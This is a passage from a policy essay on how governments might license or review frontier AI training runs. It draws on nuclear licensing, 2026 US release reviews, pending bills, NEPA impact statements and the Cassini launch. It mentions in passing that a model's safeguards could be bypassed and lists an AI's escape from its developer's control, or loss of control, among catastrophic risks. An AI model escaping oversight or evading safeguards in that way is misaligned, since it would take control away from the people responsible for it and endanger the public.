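Refusals are rare, and some were later reversed. In January 1984 a panel refused an operating licence for the Byron plant in Illinois because it had no confidence in the quality control during construction. Commonwealth Edison, the owner, had already spent billions of dollars and nearly finished the first reactor. An appeal board sent the case back for more evidence, and the panel approved the plant that October. In 1997 another panel refused a licence for a uranium enrichment plant in Louisiana, partly because of evidence that racial discrimination had influenced the choice of site. The commissioners overturned part of the ruling, but the company abandoned the project. In January 2022 the commission rejected the start-up Oklo's application for a small reactor because Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents, though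 the company was free to apply again.

Between 2007 and 2009, companies filed 18 applications to build and operate 28 new reactors. The commission granted eight of the applications and refused none on safety grounds. It found the applicant for Calvert Cliffs 3, in Maryland, ineligible because a French company owned it, an objection that intervenors had raised. The other applicants withdrew or suspended their plans, mostly because cheap natural gas had made new reactors uneconomic.

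These figures leave out the plans that companies fixed or dropped before a decision, so they may overstate how readily the NRC approves reactors. Pacific Gas and Electric gave up a reactor at Bodega Bay, California, in 1964, after the staff of the NRC's predecessor concluded that the site was unsuitable because it was close to the San Andreas fault. Because the company withdrew, the record shows no refusal. An AI board would probably also work more through conditions and withdrawals than through refusals.

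The record also suggests that a board should decide early. Byron's owner had a nearly finished plant to defend, so it had more at stake than Pacific Gas and Electric, which had hardly begun to build. For the example run, the board should therefore decide before pretraining.

### Release reviews in 2026

The United States has no licensing board for AI, but in 2026 its government began deciding when some models could reach the public. The process started with Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. The order invited developers to let the government examine advanced models before release, but stated that it did not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that much of the rest of the order concerned cyber defence, including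 a clearinghouse for finding software flaws.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm HSF Kramer calls this the first use of such controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards for public use. The department cited reports that users could bypass those safeguards, and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off every foreign national. Anthropic could not tell its American users from the others, so it shut down access worldwide. On 26 June the government restored Mythos 5 access for a small group of vetted users, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic had chosen to negotiate instead of suing, but Legion, a legal technology company, sued because its Canadian staff had lost access.

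On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only for a small group of partners, and it told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". By 8 July the administration had reportedly approved a general release. In early August it finalized the framework for such reviews but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) similarly describes approval before release as the administration's current approach. It also reports that the White House's SI Force (short for "superintelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI) has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

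"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of how companies now behave, though no statute forbids an unapproved release. A company that ignored a request would risk the government finding another power to use against it. That threat proved strong in June, when a 90-minute deadline took a major product off the market for over two weeks.

These measures all govern release, not training. The export controls applied to finished models, and OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.6 when the government asked it to wait. The company in the example could complete all 160 days of training and use the model internally before any of these reviews began. An auditor hired by the company might see the plans earlier, but the company would not need permission to start training.

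### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to give government review of frontier AI a legal basis. None of the five main proposals had become law by 4 December 2026, and any that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse. Democrats will then control Congress, which improves their bills' prospects, but Trump could still veto them.

| Proposal | Stage covered | Who decides | Power to refuse | Role for others | Latest status |
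|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar (H.R. 10538) | Development and release | Secretary of a new Department of AI | Yes | Expert board advises | Introduced in September 2026 |
| MONITOR Act | Release | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Yes | States may go further | Introduced on 3 December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Internal deployment and release, with possible limits on development | Commerce Department | Yes | States may go further | Discussion draft, December 2026 |
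| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Any stage, in an emergency | Secretary of Commerce | Temporary veto | State attorneys general may receive reports and sue | Introduced as H.R. 9925 in July 2026; revised by December |
| Hawley–Blumenthal (S. 2938) | Release | Energy Department tests | No, if the developer takes part | Congress must approve a new threshold | In committee since September 2025 |

Only the Sanders–Casar bill comes close to requiring permission to train. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would submit plans to the new department before development and need its final approval before public release. That description leaves open whether the department could reject a plan, but under the permit system Wilkins describes, a company could not begin without the department's approval. The bill would also pause advanced development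 until the department has its rules and reviews in place, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. An individual who evaded the pause or the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

The example run might never reach the permit stage, because a strict secretary could conclude that it would produce superintelligence and so fall under the permanent ban. The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The summary describes no role for the public in the secretary's decision, and the advisory board would consist of AI experts.

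The FRONTIER Act would instead let developers proceed unless the government stops them. The July version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), numbered H.R. 9925 according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or an escape from the developer's control.

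The secretary could begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, without advance notice if the danger was too urgent. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, at which the secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Together, the two orders could delay the example run by 135 days, at a cost of about $3.4 billion if the chips stood idle. A developer that broke an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, less than half the daily cost of the chips, so the fine alone might not deter the company. Wilful violators could also go to prison for up to ten years.

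This power would be hard to use before a run. Evidence of an imminent danger would normally come from testing a model, and the example run has no model on its first day. The bill also defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which the example run would pass on its fourth day. Another definition covers developers who have "initiated" such training, so a court might accept an earlier order. The bill's provisions for what happens after a run are stronger. Unless the secretary decided otherwise, an order against one model would also cover its fine-tuned versions and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs, which would close the distillation loophole.

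A stranger flaw in the July text is that it lets the regulator raise the compute threshold but not lower it. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations. The regulator could not cover those models unless Congress changed the law.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the July version and led it jointly with the Democrat Lori Trahan. By December Trahan was promoting a revised version without him. The July text would have blocked new state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reports for frontier AI. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Trahan's office, explains that this clause was aimed at laws in California, New York and Illinois. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised version, like the MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals, leaves stronger state laws in place.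 The revised version still sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The act would create a full licensing system in which independent organizations assess advanced models and the regulator must approve each one before release. It would give the current informal reviews a statutory basis but would not regulate training.

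The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier in development. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal as well as external use, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of a dangerous model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or the resources that go into developing them. If CAISI limited every run to twice the operations of the largest run so far, the example run, at three times the size of GPT-6 Astra's, would be illegal without anyone having considered it individually. The proposal has sponsors in both parties. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Democratic sponsor Sara Jacobs promises "targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous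 models. That authority would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other provisions would take 18 months. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, the main rules would take effect in mid-2028, probably too late for a run of this size.

The bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is older and narrower. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require the Energy Department to test systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. It applies to a developer once it takes steps to begin a run, so the department could demand the example run's code and data before pretraining. But the department could not refuse anything based on its findings. A developer that took part in the programme and handed over what the department requested could release its model even after a terrible test result. Non-compliance would cost at least $1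 million a day, or $160 million over the whole example run, which is about 6 percent of the price of pretraining. The programme is mainly meant to gather evidence for Congress, and the department would have to recommend a permanent system within 360 days, possibly including licences. BillTrack50 lists the bill's last action as its referral to committee on 29 September 2025, the day it was introduced.

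Two narrower bills also would not regulate the start of a training run. A bill from the Democrat Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Another bill from Sanders would stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress requires government approval before companies release AI systems, among other conditions listed by Gizmodo. This halt would use the supply of chips as leverage, without requiring anyone to judge a particular model.

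### Making a board democratic

These proposals all give the decision to a department, and so to someone the president can normally dismiss at will, rather than to a body like the NRC's five-member commission. This is a form of democratic control, since voters choose the president. But it is a weak one, because a single election covers everything from taxes to war, and voters cannot use it to express a view on the example run.

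At minimum, a licensing board needs a statute, which Congress would debate in public and a court could enforce against the board. Senate confirmation adds a public examination of each member. The FRONTIER Act's July text does not require confirmation for its main regulator, an under secretary whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint, though other under secretaries in the department need it. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* attributes the omission to a change of title, because an earlier draft gave the same duties to the director of CAISI, whom the secretary would also have appointed. If so, the omission would be easy to fix.

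Confirmation does not give experts special authority to decide how much danger is worth accepting. The July text shows how easily private organizations can end up making that judgement. It defines risk reduction as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. These organizations, licensed by the Commerce Department, would assess whether the largest developers meet that standard, so their engineers would in effect decide how many lives a medical advance is worth risking.

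Lay seats are one remedy, and Britain has used them for decades. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority licenses research on human embryos project by project, before the work begins. By law its chair cannot be a doctor or an embryo researcher, and doctors, researchers and research funders must make up fewer than half of the other members. In February 2016 the authority allowed Kathy Niakan's team at the Francis Crick Institute to edit genes in human embryos. Parliament had already settled the hardest moral question by forbidding anyone to keep an embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, so the authority could concentrate on whether the project was necessary and well designed.

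Embryo research licensing is the closest existing parallel to a board that decides on single training runs, and it shows that a lay majority can handle technical applications. But embryo research is slow, refusing a project loses little money, and a laboratory mistake does not endanger strangers. Nobody has found a limit for AI as clear as the 14-day limit on embryos. The lay members of an AI board would have to decide how much risk to accept as well as whether a company had met the standard, and they would depend heavily on the staff for the facts.

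Hearings and courts matter most to the people the board overrules. In the July text, only the developer could ask for a hearing on an emergency order. People who thought the secretary should have stopped a run would have no right to force a decision. The text does provide for published reports, notice to Congress within three days of each order, and lawsuits by state attorneys general over breaches of the reporting rules. A more democratic law would let recognized intervenors challenge an approval on the same terms as a company challenges a refusal, but opponents could then use the courts to delay every run.

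Judges would be poorly placed to decide whether the example run was safe. A reader commenting on *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill*, a review of an earlier model law, wanted technical people to decide on licences and judges to make sure the process was fair. American courts already work much like this. The FRONTIER Act would let a court set aside a final order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful, so a careful but mistaken decision would stand.

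The Center for American Progress also suggests letting Congress override restrictions on a model. Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress cannot cancel an executive decision just by voting to do so. It has to pass a law, which the president can veto. If a president blocked a company's model out of spite and vetoed a law to release it, Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. A statute could avoid this by making restrictions expire after, say, 90 days unless Congress votes to extend them. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill uses this method for its compute threshold, which the department cannot change without a vote of Congress.

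### Capture by industry

Regulators sometimes come to serve the industry they are meant to control, a problem known as capture. AI licensing boards would be vulnerable to it because a handful of rich companies hold most of the information and employ many of the people who understand it. Most people qualified to serve on a board or its staff will have worked for one of these companies or hope to do so later. The companies also have a reason to welcome a licensing system that smaller rivals cannot afford.

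Congress broke up the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, in 1974, largely because the agency was both promoting and regulating nuclear power. Three of the five main proposals could create a similar conflict by making the Commerce Department, which exists to promote American business, responsible for restraining one of the country's most valuable industries.

Private assessors add another conflict of interest. Under the July FRONTIER Act, each of the largest developers would hire its own assessor. Policy Gradients argues that competition would keep assessors honest, because they would need a good reputation and could lose their licences for shoddy work. But it also observes that developers would avoid any assessor known to be slow or expensive. They would also have reason to avoid a strict one. Credit rating agencies faced the same problem before 2008, because banks paid for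 the ratings of their own mortgage securities and could shop around for better ones.

The bill has some safeguards, including a requirement that assessors disclose their funding and show that they are independent. They would also lose their licence if models they had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless they had identified the problem and the developer had ignored them. Yet they would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Letting the board assign the assessor and collect the fee from the developer would remove much of the conflict of interest, and government testing would remove more. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that, with only about five frontier companies, government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a new private industry. Another weakness of the framework it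 reviewed was that the evaluator could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if the evaluator missed a deadline.

Evaluators who work inside a company, as in the SAFE AI Act, can be captured too, because they spend their days with the people they are checking. The NRC limits how long its resident inspectors stay at one plant for this reason, and an AI board could do the same.

Capture is a weaker objection to licensing than it first appears, because without licensing, companies would keep approving their own runs. A captured board would add little protection, though it would still produce a public record that journalists and later governments could use. The board's approval could also do harm if it reassured people who would otherwise have demanded more protection.

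### Abuse by a president

A board too close to the president could use licences to punish the president's critics. After the *Washington Post* reported on Watergate, allies of President Nixon challenged the licences of two Florida television stations owned by the paper's parent company. The White House tapes record Nixon saying that the paper would have trouble renewing its licences.

The Center for American Progress fears something similar in AI. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February 2026 over how the military could use its models, and had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, before another department put export controls on its products. The think tank imagines a president who gives the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model but denies it to the Democrats, or who blocks one company's release while allowing that of a rival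 in which his family has invested. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and the government lifted the controls after 18 days, but outsiders have no way to find out whether the motive was security or revenge.

Power over training would be more tempting to abuse than power over release. A president who blocks a release angers customers who want the product, but hardly anyone outside the company would notice if a hostile board delayed its next training run. If competitors were close behind, the company could lose its lead in a delay of a few months.

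The export controls of June 2026 were imposed without any licensing law, so refusing to pass one does not stop presidents from intervening in AI, even if opponents of licensing can reasonably conclude that no government should have such a power. A statute could narrow presidents' discretion by requiring written reasons, published criteria and quick access to a court. The FRONTIER Act tries to go further by making its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over any restriction imposed in another way. But a president who cited foreign access or a supply-chain problem instead could argue that the clause did not apply.

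Members from both parties with fixed terms would offer better protection, because a president would need to corrupt or replace several people. But in June 2025 Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, years before his term was due to end. Since 2020 the Supreme Court has also narrowed Congress's power to protect agency heads from dismissal. An American board might therefore have to rely more on open hearings and the courts than on its members' independence.

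### Constitutional limits on approval rules

A company refused permission could challenge the law itself, most promisingly under the First Amendment, since American courts are very suspicious of rules that require government permission to speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film licensing system because it lacked safeguards. The Court required a censor to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film and carry the burden of proof there. In 1999 a federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to software in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, holding that the export licensing of encryption code was unconstitutional. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place because the government loosened its rules first.

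These cases make it harder to defend requiring permission to release a model than requiring permission to train one. Publishing a model's weights looks somewhat like publishing code, although people cannot read weights the way programmers read code. Nothing would be published during the example run, so a court could treat it as an industrial process. The company would reply that training is how it prepares what the model will say, and that the government cannot avoid the First Amendment by controlling the inputs to speech. It could cite the Supreme Court's 1983 decision striking down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. The government's best answer would be that it was regulating the model's danger rather than its opinions, but that answer would fail if the board ever asked about the model's politics.

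Opponents could also argue that Congress had left too much to the board. A statute must contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the board's decision, but courts apply this test leniently. The Supreme Court has struck down federal laws for failing it only in 1935, and the NRC has worked for decades under standards as broad as "adequate protection" of the public. A law allowing the example run only if its risk was acceptable would probably survive, especially if Congress listed the factors to weigh. A president who built the same system without Congress would have a weaker legal case. Under the "major questions" doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance, and export-control law does not mention permission to train an AI model.

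The Constitution also makes it harder to give ordinary citizens the final decision. People who exercise significant federal power on a continuing basis count as officers of the United States, and only the president, a court or the head of a department can appoint them, so a lottery alone cannot. Congress could perhaps have the secretary formally appoint whoever the lottery selected, or let the citizens recommend a decision that the board must either adopt or publicly explain rejecting. The second arrangement is legally safer, but the board would keep the power to refuse the example run.

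## Environmental-style impact review

A company that wants to build a nuclear power plant in the United States usually needs an environmental impact statement as well as a safety review. The statement is a published study of the project's likely effects and alternatives, which an agency must complete before it decides whether to approve the project. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, imposes this requirement. A similar law for AI would make an agency explain publicly why the example run should go ahead and what the company could do instead, but it would not give anyone a new power to stop the run.

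### From trigger to lawsuit

The procedure starts when a federal agency proposes a "major federal action" that would significantly affect the environment. Building a dam counts, and so does giving a private company a permit to build one. If the agency doubts that the effects will be significant, it can write a shorter assessment first. Most projects never need a full environmental impact statement.

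When a full statement is necessary, the agency announces it and asks which effects and alternatives to study, a stage called scoping. Traditionally, it then publishes a draft, takes comments for at least 45 days, and answers them in a final statement. Finally, the agency announces its choice and the reasons for it in a record of decision. A White House council used to set common rules for these steps but rescinded them in early 2025. Agencies now follow their own procedures, and several no longer promise to take comments on a draft.

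People the decision would harm can then sue. The court asks whether the agency took a "hard look" at the consequences. *Using AI in NEPA Review* (Saren 2025) traces this test to *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a ski resort in Washington State. The Supreme Court explained there that NEPA forbids uninformed decisions but not unwise ones. The Forest Service had to discuss ways to protect a herd of mule deer, but it did not have to adopt any of them. By the same logic, an agency could find that the example run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, approve it anyway, and still comply with NEPA. A court that finds a study inadequate can send it back and sometimes halt the project in the meantime, but it cannot order the agency to reject the project.

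In May 2025 the Supreme Court made these lawsuits harder to win with its ruling in *Seven County*, a case about an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. An appeals court had faulted the federal railway regulator for not looking far enough into the drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed 8–0. It held that courts owe agencies substantial deference and that the regulator did not have to study projects separate from the railway in time and place, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025) reports that Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, summed up the courts' role as "Deference". Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision* adds that a flawed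 statement does not always cancel the approval, and that agencies need not analyse effects they have no authority to prevent.

### Private runs and the data centres that host them

According to the *Seven County* opinion, reproduced in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*, NEPA covers certain projects "built, funded, or approved by the Federal Government". The company in the example run uses its own money and chips and needs no federal permission, so no agency has a decision to explain under NEPA.

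Biotechnology had the same gap. In 1984 a federal judge halted a University of California field test of genetically altered bacteria because the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had approved it without an adequate environmental study. The NIH rules bound only institutions it funded, so a company without that funding could have released the same bacteria without NIH approval.

A federal licensing law could bring AI training runs under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). If a company needed a federal permit to train a model, granting the permit would be a federal action and could require an impact statement, as a reactor licence often does. Congress could exempt the licensing board, or a court might decide that the board's own safety review was an adequate substitute, an exception that *Major NEPA Cases* lists as the "functional equivalence doctrine". Even if NEPA applied, it would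 fit AI badly because it covers effects caused by changes to the physical environment. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not have to study neighbours' fear of restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island. A cyberattack carried out with a stolen model might fall outside the law for a similar reason, so a statute for AI would need its own definition of an impact.

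Data centres deal with government more often than training does, because they need power lines, air permits for gas turbines and sometimes federal land. States and cities issue most of the permits. Lawyers speak of a "small federal handle" when a federal agency controls only one piece of a private project and has to decide how much of the rest to study. If the company behind the example run wanted to fill two acres of wetland for its building, the Army Corps of Engineers would study the wetland and perhaps the building. After *Seven County*, it would have little reason to study the models, because it has no authority over training. One could argue that the Court's point about separate projects doesn't apply here, because training is the whole purpose of the building, whereas the oil wells in Utah were other people's projects. The Court's point about authority would still apply.

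Reviews of data centres therefore cover electricity, water, noise and air pollution. At an assumed 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the example run would draw about 525 megawatts. The chips would draw about the same power if they were used to answer customers' questions for those 100 days. A review could therefore measure the building's electricity and water use without revealing that anyone planned to train a frontier model there.

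A January 2025 order by President Biden came closer to connecting the two. It offered federal land for AI data centres and called for evaluations of the national-security implications of models developed there. President Trump revoked it that July and told agencies to look for ways to exempt data centres from full environmental review. His order also presumed that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger NEPA.

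### The Cassini launch

American approvals of spacecraft carrying nuclear material are the closest precedent for an impact review of a single training run. In October 1997 NASA launched Cassini towards Saturn with 72 pounds of plutonium dioxide to fuel its three electrical generators. A failed launch could have released some of the plutonium. The spacecraft was also due to pass about 700 miles above the Earth in August 1999 to gain speed, and a mistake during the pass could have sent the spacecraft into the atmosphere.

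NASA published its impact statement for the Cassini mission in 1995. It compared the planned launch with three alternatives: a 1999 launch using two Space Shuttles, a 2001 launch on a route that avoided the Earth, and no mission. When new safety analyses changed the risk estimates, NASA published a supplement. The *Final Supplemental Environmental Impact Statement for the Cassini Mission* (1997) records that the agency sent out more than 150 copies of the draft and received 16 letters in reply, 12 of them from private individuals.

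The impact statement left NASA free to approve its own mission, but a presidential directive required a second, separate review and gave the White House the power to refuse the launch. Coordinators from four agencies, with an adviser from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and about 50 supporting experts, checked NASA's safety analysis and ran their own. They found no significant differences between the two analyses, according to *Space Exploration* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. NASA issued its record of decision in August 1997, asked the White House for permission to launch, and received it on 3 October.

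NASA's 1997 estimates for accidents that would release plutonium were as follows. The deaths are extra cancer deaths worldwide over 50 years.

| Stage | Probability | Average deaths if it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in 19,200 | 0.11 |
| Early launch | 1 in 1,490 | 0.08 |
| Late launch | 1 in 476 | 0.04 |
| Earth flyby | 1 in 1.25 million | 120 |

Multiplying each accident's probability by the deaths it would cause and adding the results gives about 0.00025 expected deaths, or one death for every 4,000 such missions. A flyby accident accounts for more than a third of that total, even though it is by far the least likely.

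NASA also published its uncertainty. At the 95 percent confidence level, the risk was about 100 times the best estimate. In the two years between the 1995 statement and the supplement, the best estimate rose about 120-fold for early launch accidents and about 250-fold for late ones, and fell by a factor of 17 for the flyby. The estimates changed this much even though the Department of Energy had been testing this type of generator for 12 years. Nobody has comparable tests for a model that does not exist yet, so a first estimate of the risk from the example run could easily be off by more.

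Opponents of the launch disputed the casualty estimates. *A Scientific Critique of the Accident Risks from the Cassini Space Mission*, published on a campaign website, recalculated the casualties and argued for smaller, more frequent missions on solar power. Two groups went to court on 7 October, six days before the planned launch, arguing that NASA had played down the effects of re-entry and dismissed solar power too quickly. They also pointed out that the agency had grossly underestimated the chance of a disaster like the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. This last argument seems to me the best of the three, because it gives a reason to distrust the estimates without requiring opponents to produce better ones.

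The groups lost within days in *Hawaii County Green Party v. Clinton* (1997). The US District Court for the District of Hawaii found that NASA had considered both re-entry and solar power, and it deferred to the agency's expertise. It also held that the president is not an "agency" under NEPA, so nobody could use that law to challenge the White House approval. The groups should have sued in August, when NASA finished its own decision. By October a fuelled rocket was on the launch pad, so delay was dangerous and cost about $1 million a day. Courts had also refused to stop two earlier nuclear-powered missions, Galileo in 1989 and Ulysses in 1990.

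Cassini flew past the Earth without incident. That is weak evidence for NASA's risk estimates, since the mission would very probably have gone well even if the true risk had been ten times higher.

A review of a training run would have to end, and the courts would have to hear any challenge to it, before the company reserved its chips. The example run's chips cost about $25 million a day, 25 times what a day of delay would have cost NASA, so a judge who weighed the cost of waiting would be even less willing to stop a run once the chips were ready.

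Cassini was an easier case in other ways. NASA knew how much plutonium was on board and could test what fire and impact did to its casing. Even a 99th-percentile flyby accident would have caused about 450 deaths. A frontier model has no such ceiling, and the harm it does depends partly on the people who use or steal it.

### The 2019 rules for nuclear launches

In August 2019 President Trump replaced the launch-approval step, which dated from 1977, but kept the duty to write impact statements. The White House's *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems* sets numerical guidelines based on the radiation dose any member of the public might receive. The chance of an accident that exposes someone to more than 25 rem, about 80 years of natural background radiation, should not exceed 1 in 100,000.

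The rules also require more senior approval for riskier government launches. The head of the agency that sponsors a mission can approve most of them. If the chance of a dose above 25 rem is 1 in a million or more, or if a reactor uses more highly enriched fuel, the launch needs the president's authorization, which the White House science director can usually give. The Secretary of Transportation licenses commercial launches. A standing board has replaced the temporary panels that, according to Helton, Garman and colleagues, had reviewed launches since the 1960s. The board looks for gaps in the safety analysis but does not have to run its own, although Cassini's reviewers did. The rules were still on the Office of Space Commerce's *U.S. Space Policies* list in August 2026. They may soon be used more often, as the government plans to put reactors in orbit as early as 2028, according to the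 law firm Pillsbury.

Under these rules, Cassini would have fallen almost exactly on the threshold between a NASA decision and a White House decision. The chance of a flyby accident was 1 in 1.25 million, and the chance that the spacecraft would go out of control and hit the Earth years later was 1 in 5 million. Together these come to 1 in a million, assuming that either accident would have exposed someone to more than 25 rem. The estimate was uncertain by a factor of about 100 in each direction, so it could hardly settle who should decide.

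A similar tiered review system for AI should not depend on a company's estimate of its own risk, because the company could get a less strict reviewer by slightly lowering its estimate. The size of the training run is a cruder measure of risk, but it is harder for the company to adjust.

### An impact statement for the example run

In 2017 the legal scholar Andrew Selbst suggested that police departments publish "algorithmic impact statements", modelled on NEPA's, before they adopt software that predicts crime. For frontier training, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests risk assessments and pre-approvals tied to the amount of computation, and reports on data centre use. Pre-approval would add a power to refuse, which NEPA lacks, and the reports would link each data centre to the models trained in it.

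NASA's supplement offers a workable template. Adapted to the example run, its table of contents might look like this:

| Chapter | Contents | Possible before training? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | What the model is for, and why it needs 3×10^27 operations | Yes |
| 2. Alternatives | The proposed run; a run one-tenth the size; a six-month delay; no run | Costs and dates, yes; differences in risk, roughly |
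| 3. Setting | Power and water use, security, who could be harmed, what rival models can already do | Mostly |
| 4. Foreseeable capabilities | Predicted loss, likely scores on dangerous tasks, test results from the previous model | Loss, fairly well; abilities, as wide ranges |
| 5. Worst cases | Theft of the weights, help with a biological weapon, an autonomous cyberattack, loss of control | How each could happen, yes; how likely it is, hardly |
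| 6. Mitigation | Protection of the weights, tests on day 30, conditions for stopping, limits on internal deployment | The plans, yes; whether they work, no |
| 7. Missing information | Each important unknown, and when tests should resolve it | Yes |
| 8. Irreversible commitments | The $2.5 billion, and weights that nobody can recall after a theft | Yes |
| 9. Comments and replies | The public's objections and the agency's answers | After the draft |

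The purpose stated in the first chapter would determine much of the rest of the review. If the purpose is to have the world's most capable model by next summer, then a smaller run, a delay and no run all fail by definition. If the purpose is to help medical researchers, the smaller run might be good enough. Its pretraining would take ten days and cost about $250 million. The agency should therefore write this chapter itself instead of copying the company's version.

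If the chips sat idle, a six-month delay would cost about $4.6 billion, more than the pretraining. The company would surely cite that figure, but it could use the chips for other work during the delay, and a fair comparison would subtract the value of that work.

The fifth chapter would cause the most argument. Federal rules once required agencies to analyse the worst case when important information was missing. In 1986 the White House council replaced this with a duty to consider unlikely catastrophes, as long as the analysis had credible scientific support and was not "pure conjecture". The Supreme Court accepted the change in *Robertson*, and the council rescinded the newer duty along with its other rules in 2025. A company could dismiss almost any account of losing control of a model as conjecture, so a statute would have to say what evidence is enough, such as an earlier model having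 done something similar in a test.

Because chapters 4 to 6 would be partly guesswork on the first day, the agency would need to publish supplements, as NASA did. It could publish one after the tests on day 30 and another after pretraining ends. Some of the security details would have to stay secret.

### Whether published reasons are worth the paperwork

The argument for impact statements is that officials decide more carefully when they must compare alternatives in writing and answer objections, and that outsiders can check their reasoning. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". Officials would have to state the criteria in a record of decision. Such a record would also have helped outsiders judge whether the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 were about security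 or revenge.

Nuclear power supplies evidence for both sides. In 1971, in a lawsuit by opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant, a federal appeals court ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to weigh environmental harm in every licensing case. The commission's general rules for applying NEPA had required applicants to submit environmental reports, but licensing panels could ignore them unless somebody objected. The ruling improved how the commission made decisions, but it also delayed new reactor licences for about a year and a half while the commission rewrote its procedures.

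Critics often complain that agencies write for judges instead of readers. Final statements from the 2010s averaged more than 600 pages, partly because an agency that leaves something out may lose in court. Yet agencies won about 80 percent of the NEPA appeals decided between 2013 and 2022, according to the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster permitting. Opponents can still gain from a lawsuit they lose if the developer runs out of money or patience during the delay. *Seven County* should reduce both the padding and the lawsuits, but also make it easier for an agency to get away with a thin study.

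Hyperdimensional's *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI* objects to state bills that would require a vast range of AI developers and ordinary businesses to write assessments before they build or use AI models. A bakery that screens job applications with a chatbot would gain little from writing one. The objection is much weaker when only a few very large training runs a year need review. Even a $20 million study would add less than 1 percent to the pretraining cost of the example run, so the time a study takes matters more than its cost.

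I think the more serious problem is that a review can be thorough and change nothing. If the company wrote the statement and the agency had no power to refuse the run, the review would inform the public without authorizing anything. California's Environmental Quality Act partly remedies this by forbidding state and local agencies to approve a project with significant environmental effects if a feasible alternative or safeguard would substantially reduce them. If the agency finds none feasible and still wants to approve the project, it must explain in writing why the benefits outweigh the remaining harm. Under a similar rule for AI, a licensing board could not approve the example run until it had shown, with evidence a court could examine, why a run a tenth of the size would not be enough.

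## Citizens' assemblies

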